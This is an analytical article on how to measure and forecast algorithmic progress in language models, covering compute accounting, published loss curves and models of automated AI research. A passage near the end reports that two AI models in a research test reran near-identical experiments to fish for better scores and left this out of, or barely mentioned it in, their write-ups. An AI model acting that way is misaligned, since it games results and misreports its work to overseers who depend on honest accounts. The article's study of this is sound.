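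Josephson notes that the final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1-405B. Dividing each model's training compute by its GPU-hours shows where this 11-fold difference came from.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
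| FLOP per second per GPU | About 330 trillion | About 340 trillion |

Nearly all of the saving came from doing less arithmetic, since each GPU did useful work at about the same rate in both runs. Without the design for the H800, though, DeepSeek might have lost much of that saving to chips waiting for data. DeepSeek also used 8-bit arithmetic for most of its matrix multiplications, which should have made each chip faster, so the mixture of experts probably slowed each chip somewhat.

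Chip designers also adapt to models. The B200 does matrix multiplications twice as fast per clock cycle as the H100 in each of its processing units, but it computes the exponentials needed for softmax no faster. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that, for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, so making the matrix units faster would hardly help. Their software approximates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which takes more operations but less time. Nvidia then doubled the speed of exponentials in the B300, from 16 to 32 per cycle in each processing unit, which mainly benefits attention. The approximation should save less time on the B300, because the hardware now provides part of the speedup that the software provided on the B200.

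Specialised chips can also make it harder to try other model designs. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect better designs, such as text diffusion models. Measured progress would then cover only one family of models, and nobody would know how well the neglected ones might have performed.

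### Millidge on constraints to scaling

In his August 2026 essay, Millidge argues that architecture research mainly serves to remove bottlenecks to scaling, not to lower the loss at a fixed number of parameters and FLOP. Some of these bottlenecks are mathematical. Normalizing queries and keys hardly changes the loss of a small model but prevents instability in a large one. Other bottlenecks come from hardware. Grouped-query attention stores fewer keys and values per token, which reduces the data a trained model must read to generate each new token. Millidge credits it and similar methods with extending usable context lengths from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. A count of training FLOP would show almost none of that benefit.

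He describes design as a trade-off between three resources. On GPUs, memory bandwidth (the rate of moving data) is the most expensive, followed by compute and then memory capacity. A mixture of experts uses more memory capacity to save bandwidth and compute, which is a good trade on a GPU. On chips from Groq and Cerebras, which rely on fast internal memory, the order is reversed and the same trade may be a bad one. The same saving in FLOP therefore saves different amounts of money on the two types of chip.

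The essay contains no measurements, but its argument can be tested. Millidge expects bottlenecks to start as small inefficiencies and grow with scale, so the gains from removing them should grow too. In their LSTM experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that gains from the transformer grew with scale but gains from later refinements hardly did, perhaps because the models were too small for the problems Millidge describes to appear.

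### Reporting FLOP, time and cost

A study can avoid double counting by reporting each factor in the cost of training separately:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization) × price of chip time

Suppose a new method and a new chip arrive together, with these invented figures:

| | Old | New | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2× |
| Peak speed per chip | 300 trillion FLOP/s | 900 trillion FLOP/s | 3× |
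| Utilization | 30% | 45% | 1.5× |
| Chip-hours | 123,000 | 13,700 | 9× |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | 0.5× |
| Cost | $185,000 | $41,000 | 4.5× |

Only the 2× is algorithmic progress in the sense of less training compute. The 9× in chip-hours already includes it, so multiplying the two would count it twice. Someone could make the same mistake with contests that measure time, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, by adding their speed-ups to a separate estimate of FLOP savings.

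Utilization is the hardest factor to assign because it depends on the method, the software and the chip together. Researchers should therefore state which peak throughput and number format they used. They should also run the old method with modern software on the new chip and, where they can, the new method on the old chip. FlashAttention-3 relies on features that the A100 lacks, and in such cases researchers can only report the combined gain from chip and software.

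## How much of AI progress is due to algorithms rather than more compute?

On a logarithmic scale, growth in effective compute is the sum of growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose training compute grows by 4.1× a year and algorithmic efficiency by 2.8×. Counted in doublings, the yearly growth is

log₂ 4.1 + log₂ 2.8 = 2.04 + 1.49 ≈ 3.5

Compute supplies 58% of these doublings and better algorithms supply the other 42%.

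Epoch AI's 2026 figure for training compute growth is slightly higher, at about 5× a year since 2020, which raises compute's share to 61%. The rate of algorithmic progress affects the split much more, because estimates of it vary so widely. The table assumes compute grows 5× a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× (Patel and Han) | 71% | 29% |
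| 2.8× (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 61% | 39% |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 41% | 59% |
| 16× (Scher's median) | 37% | 63% |

The two higher rates include gains from post-training, while the two lower ones cover only pretraining. Anthropic's 2025 estimate, which lists post-training separately, is that effective compute grew 35-fold a year. More training compute accounted for 40% of the doublings, better pretraining algorithms for 29% and post-training enhancements for 31%.

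An industry-wide growth rate may also be wrong for a particular developer. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and growth of 5× a year would have raised that to almost 10^27 by 2026. If a developer's training compute grew only from 3.8 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP over those two years while its algorithms improved by 2.8× a year, algorithms would account for about two thirds of its growth in effective compute.

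Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law study, goes further and thinks algorithmic progress has been fast enough to dominate the growth in capability, according to 机器之心. He was referring to the compute in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

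### Dividing a fall in loss between two causes

A fall in loss is harder to divide between compute and algorithms, because each doubling of effective compute removes less loss than the one before. Each cause therefore gets more credit if it is counted first than if it is counted second. Suppose the reducible loss starts at 1 and falls as C^−0.15, where C is effective compute. Compute grows 100-fold, and better algorithms increase effective compute another 10-fold. More compute alone would lower the reducible loss to 0.501, better algorithms alone would lower it to 0.708, and both together would lower it to 0.355.

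| Order | Loss removed by compute | Loss removed by algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 0.499 | 0.146 | 23% |
| Algorithms first | 0.353 | 0.292 | 45% |
| Average of the two | 0.426 | 0.219 | 34% |

The last row gives the Shapley values from game theory, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order of adding the causes. Here they are close to the result of counting doublings, which gives algorithms a third of the credit. The two methods can differ more when the formula has separate terms for parameters and data, because better algorithms may shrink one term much more than the other.

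Using Shapley values, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed about 45% of the improvement in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to larger datasets. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the uncertainty ranges from their study as 30–55% for compute, 25–70% for algorithms and 10–30% for data.

In language modelling, the same paper found that compute contributed more than algorithms did between 2012 and 2023. The estimated halving times for the two fields are almost the same, so the likely reason is that compute budgets grew faster for language models. As a rough check, the models in the dataset span about 27 doublings of compute, compared with 16.5 doublings from better algorithms over the same eleven years. If budgets grew by that whole range, compute supplied about 62% of the combined doublings.

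### Progress that needs both

These shares do not measure how much progress there would have been without more compute. In the SAT-solving experiment by Fichte and colleagues, for example, new hardware alone added 27 solved problems, new software alone added 41, and both together added 138, so 70 of the additional problems required both. The Shapley method assigns half of those 70 to each factor. This gives hardware 62 problems (45%) and software 76 (55%), even though the new software would have added only 41 without the new hardware.

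The same problem arises with language models when an algorithm helps mainly at large scale, as the transformer did. A developer that never increased its compute budget would have gained much less from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Without the transformer, developers would also have had much less reason to pay for enormous training runs, because LSTMs improve so slowly with extra compute.

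Growth accounting also counts only the compute used in the final training run, so if a company uses thousands of chips to find a better method, the whole benefit counts as algorithmic progress.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further), starting with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure of progress and as a basis for shared safety standards.

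On the test text, which comes from OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 (a perplexity of 2.5) and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 (a perplexity of 2.1). An unreleased model from November 2026 reached a loss of 0.732.

Cotra and Denain, of METR, estimate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so it does not affect this ratio. Other ways of fitting the trend make the recent fall between four and ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

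Another possible explanation, besides faster algorithmic progress or a large increase in training compute, is that OpenAI put off scaling up its base models while it concentrated on reasoning, then applied about two years of pretraining research at once. The earlier part of the curve fits this explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but GPT-5.5 did not improve on it much.

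If OpenAI did apply a backlog of research, the rate since February overstates how fast new discoveries are being made. By METR's two lines, the loss fell by about 0.19 in the four years from GPT-3.5's release to November 2026, which is roughly 0.05 a year, or a third of the recent rate.

The measurements themselves may also distort the curve:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token could stay level while the model improved. The change came in 2024, however, so it cannot explain a break in 2026.
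- The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.
- Recent models train on more code, so they may have improved more on OpenAI's codebase than on other text.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against the last of these objections. Ivanov measured the perplexity of open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. The three measures correlated strongly, and the main result was about the same with each. But open models may not have shifted towards code in the same way as OpenAI's.

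Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response. These are some of the figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
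| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or 0.04 a year if the period runs to the unreleased model. This speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times is much smaller than OpenAI's, and it depends on a few models over a few months.

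METR also finds the acceleration less clear at Anthropic. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that the difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That would make sense if OpenAI had a backlog of research to apply and Anthropic did not. The two companies used different test texts, so Anthropic's lower losses are not evidence that its models predict text better.

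### Turning a loss curve into an algorithmic gain

Converting either curve into a compute-equivalent gain requires each model's training compute and a scaling curve for an older method on the same test text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would supply the compute, but the scaling curve requires several models of different sizes, all trained with the same older method.

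The answer depends heavily on that scaling curve. Suppose GPT-4o's training method follows L = E + K/C^0.15 on OpenAI's code. The table shows how much compute that method would need to reach GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, for three invented values of the floor, E.

| Floor, E | Compute needed, as a multiple of GPT-4o's | Algorithmic gain if Astra used 5 times GPT-4o's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6× | 1.2× |
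| 0.5 | 18× | 3.7× |
| 0.6 | 69× | 14× |

The same two losses could therefore reflect almost no algorithmic progress or a lot. If Astra used 20 times as much compute as GPT-4o, the first two rows would show no algorithmic gain.

Pachocki proposes that governments or companies use published losses to limit development, but this could make the losses less reliable. Kaplan objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training. According to 机器之心, he thinks this would have almost no downside for them, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss.

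### Gains after pretraining

Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that happens after the base model is finished. Anthropic compared the losses with scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss on the developer's own test text | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
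| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, despite having a clearly lower loss. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that ratio, a 22-point gain would correspond to a fall in loss of about 0.06, or nearly three years of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. A given fall in loss probably adds fewer points than this ratio implies, since some of GPT-4.5's gain may have come from better post-training.

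The disagreement in 2026 runs in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index broke its trend at that time. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, their hypothesis is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those they write while reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly.

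This explains o3 well. It also explains 2026 only if gains from using output tokens slowed at OpenAI just as pretraining sped up, so that the sum kept rising at the old rate. That coincidence is possible but needs its own evidence. A simpler possibility is that equal falls in loss do not produce equal rises in the index.

The indices broke from their trends at other times. The blogger nostalgebraist split the capability index by company in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger suggests that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten about a year earlier. Some observers instead attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that accelerate AI research.

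However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that when reasoning models arrived, developers also began to use more compute for each answer and more reinforcement learning in post-training. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. The result also fits METR's hypothesis, because a model has fewer chances to benefit from extra output under these limits.

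Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. The analysis predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of their progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than a lower pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models.

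The remaining 48% combines better pretraining methods with more pretraining compute. If compute accounted for 61% of that 48%, as in the simple accounting, then about 29% of the rise in open models' scores came from more pretraining compute, 19% from better pretraining algorithms and data, and 52% from later improvements. But the 52% isn't all algorithmic progress, because it includes gains from using more compute for reinforcement learning and for longer answers.

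## How fast will algorithms improve from here?

A forecaster can extend the measured rate of algorithmic progress into the future or model the research that produces it. One of the best-known extensions assumed a rate that turned out to be much too slow. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, using the amount of computation in brains and evolution as a guide. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, which is a gain of 1.3× to 1.4× a year, or 4× to 8× over six years. Patel and Han's small experiments imply a gain of at least 15× over six years, and the usual estimate of 2.8× a year implies about 480×.

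Anson Ho discusses that forecast in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Cotra chose a low rate partly because systems may improve more on benchmarks than in real use. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that the low rate may have made this date more than a decade too late. Cotra's more recent estimates fall in the 2030s.

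*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives the pace of algorithmic progress as a multiple of what human researchers would achieve alone. The multiple is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 50 by September 2027. Outsiders can't check the figure for 2026, because AI companies have different ways of reporting how much AI speeds up their research. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, calculates progress from investment in research, with diminishing returns, instead of using a fixed rate.

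### How research could speed itself up

The usual model has one main parameter, r, the returns to research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2^r, so it doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets the developer run more AI researchers on those chips, so each doubling of total effort multiplies the number of researchers by 2^r. But the next doubling takes twice as much work. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

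2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and progress accelerates, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. The formula can't hold forever when r is above 1, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, and efficiency would be infinite by the end of it.

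Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. In its model, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by only 2^p, which is a 23% increase at the median p of 0.3. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency would shorten the doubling time by about 30%. At r = 3.6, each doubling takes 14% less time, and at r = 0.4 it takes 37% more.

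### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the ratio of the two:

r = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses staff growth at the leading AI companies, which has been about 2.4× a year since ChatGPT's release. Efficiency has to grow faster than that for r to exceed 1. The table applies this staff growth to several measured rates of algorithmic progress.

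| Measured gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 0.55 |
| 1.9× (Patel and Han) | 0.75 |
| 2.8× (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 1.2 |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 2.7 |
| 16× (Scher's median) | 3.2 |

Different estimates of past progress therefore lead to different conclusions about whether automated research would accelerate. Staff growth is also a rough measure of research effort, because it leaves out academics, whose ideas the companies use. If total research effort grew more slowly than company staff, r would be higher.

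The same relation suggests that progress will slow if AI does not take over the research, because companies cannot more than double their staff every year for long. If r is 1.07 and staff grows 1.2× a year, the yearly gain in efficiency would eventually fall to about 1.2×.

Tadepalli also collected published estimates for different fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
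| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Forethought's own range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It started from computer vision and made a series of adjustments:

| Reason for adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | | 1.4 |
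| Efficient training also produces more capable researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| The easiest ideas run out by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are guesses. The factor of 9/16 comes from attributing the whole gap between the nine-month and 16-month halving times for image classification to the growing scale of hardware, although the two studies also measured different things. Without this adjustment, Forethought's method would give a final estimate of about 2.1.

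In Forethought's simulations, AI that fully automates the research has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of overall AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. Much of this comes from an assumed jump at the start, when AI labour makes software progress about eight times as fast. A year at that speed would bring eight years of software progress, which Forethought counts as four years of overall AI progress. The value of r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down, so progress could be very fast for a while even with r below 1.

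Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, because cheaper AI labour helps less and less if some tasks still need people. He estimates from METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work still left to humans. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

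### Do scale-dependent gains inflate r?

Some methods save more compute as training runs grow, so part of the measured progress comes from growing budgets. That part would disappear if hardware were fixed. Ho thinks existing models overstate r for this reason. He also thinks many of them assume too slow a rate of progress, about 3× a year instead of 10×, which has the opposite effect. On balance, he now considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question. He gives perhaps a 15% chance of software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year.

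Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but expects the error to be small. It depends on how much compute grows between the discovery of a method and the measurement of its gain. A method worth 1.1× at first might be worth 4× after training runs have grown a thousandfold, and using the 4× would badly exaggerate progress with fixed compute. Davidson guesses that companies instead compare each new model with the previous year's methods. He illustrates this with invented numbers:

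| | Measured at the new scale | Measured at the old scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods need to match the result | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The old scale is the right one for a forecast with fixed hardware. The logarithm of 2.5 is about three quarters of the logarithm of 3.3, so using a gain of 2.5× instead of 3.3× lowers r by about a quarter. The correction is modest, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

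Davidson's reply also applies mainly to the companies' private figures. Published estimates of r often use long-run trends from public models, and compute grew far more over those periods. If progress at constant training compute were half as fast, r would halve. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that this could "very plausibly" block an explosion. But halving Forethought's median of 1.2 would be double counting, because the factor of 9/16 already allows for fixed hardware.

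Scale-dependence could also help an explosion that starts later. Forethought's notes on such algorithms suggest that each new level of compute makes new methods worth finding. If automation arrives when companies can train with 10^32 FLOP, AI researchers may find many improvements that would not work at 10^27. Past progress would then be weak evidence of how many improvements remain.

### Four possible limits

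#### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. Barnett (2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 GPUs, or with no more total compute than GPT-2's training run. This supports the view that researchers could still discover a lot with a fixed amount of hardware. But among the innovations that took substantial compute, the amount used doubled each year, and the half that needed the most compute may have produced most of the gain.

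Evidence from the leading companies is also mixed. According to Ho, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. But Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, though they were guessing about a situation they had not experienced. If they were right, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips could make progress six times as fast, provided they did not duplicate each other's work.

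In Forethought's model, labour and experiments have equal weight in research, and r is proportional to labour's weight. If that weight were a third instead of a half, the median r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8.

#### Data

If most measured progress comes from better data, forecasts also depend on whether data can keep improving. Today developers can filter the web or pay experts to demonstrate their skills. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes time and compute. Forethought also expects AI to be worse at using techniques it invents than existing ones, because it learned the existing ones from millions of human-written posts and programs.

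Forethought argues that these problems would slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating, because even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. It thinks data problems are unlikely to more than double the total time. The argument works only if the proportional slowdown stays about the same. If good data became harder to make with every generation, r would fall. Better data could also weaken the compute limit, because AI might, as Ho notes, make rapid progress just by building better practice environments.

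#### Dividing the work

Most models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress. Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some steps have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement. AI researchers have to wait for training runs, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

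Better tools for coordinating AI agents can let more of them work productively at once. Trammell describes three cases. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecast holds. If they improve more slowly than the supply grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Nobody has yet measured which case applies.

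#### How much room is left

Efficiency can't improve forever. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, and assumes that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28. That suggests a gap of about four orders of magnitude, or two to six allowing for uncertainty. Forethought adds another four to ten for ways that AI could learn more efficiently than the brain, such as better teaching material and learning rules that biology can't use. The total room for improvement is then 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In Forethought's model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit.

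The lower part of this range has some support, because humans show that efficient learning is possible. The upper part depends on several guesses, and Forethought admits that it implies far larger gains than anyone has measured.

### What AI researchers can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki set goals of building an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2026 Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported a test of the harder skill, the one needed for the second goal. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

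GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which seems to have been adapted from earlier work, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without a correction for slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until random variation gave a better score. Fable 5's notes describe this as fishing for better results, but its write-up barely mentions it, and Sol's write-up omits it.

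Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, failed to match the human method even though it was probably in their training data. They had trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out. A single test of a few models can't measure how fast models are improving, though. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI does better when it can improve a score through many quick trials. Karpathy set an AI agent to edit a training program, run a short experiment, keep any improvement and repeat. This made his GPT-2 training 11% faster, according to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (2026). *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that another AI system made a piece of GPU code more than 15% faster than the best human version. It also lists four NanoGPT speedrun records made with help from AI, but credits humans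 with deeper contributions such as the Muon optimizer. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that scores on PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can post-train other models, rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, agents inside AI companies already run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. To make the estimate, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how automated each one was.

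A share of 26% limits how much Claude can speed up research, but doesn't determine the actual speed-up. If Claude did its part instantly and for free, and research needed every kind of task in fixed proportions, the remaining 74% would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or 1.35×. Tadepalli's baseline lets extra work on some tasks partly make up for less on others, which raises the limit to about 2.2×. With fixed proportions, a share of 90% would allow a speed-up of 10×. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last tasks, which may also be the hardest.

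### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Companies could publish the comparison Davidson asks for, which tests each year's new methods at the previous year's scale. If research staff keep growing by 2.4× a year, gains well above 2.4× at the old scale would support the optimists, and gains well below that would support the sceptics. As AI does more of the work, the companies would have to count AI labour as research effort, or r would look too high.

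Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and the same amount of time to work on it. Sceptics would expect extra agents to stop helping once the group reaches a fairly small size. Optimists would expect the number of agents that can usefully work together to rise quickly as coordination tools improve. Running the test with a fixed budget for experiments would also show to what extent compute limits the agents.

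Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test. It would be strong evidence of progress if the models matched new human methods they had not seen, or if AI invented a method that other developers adopted for their largest models, as they adopted Muon. Another record in a contest that rewards thousands of quick trials would be much weaker evidence.

The most direct evidence would come from a company whose AI does most of the research while its compute grows slowly. Optimists expect its yearly efficiency gains to grow, while sceptics expect a brief jump and then a slowdown. Outsiders may not see this happen, which is one reason *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges governments to find out how much of their research the leading companies have automated.
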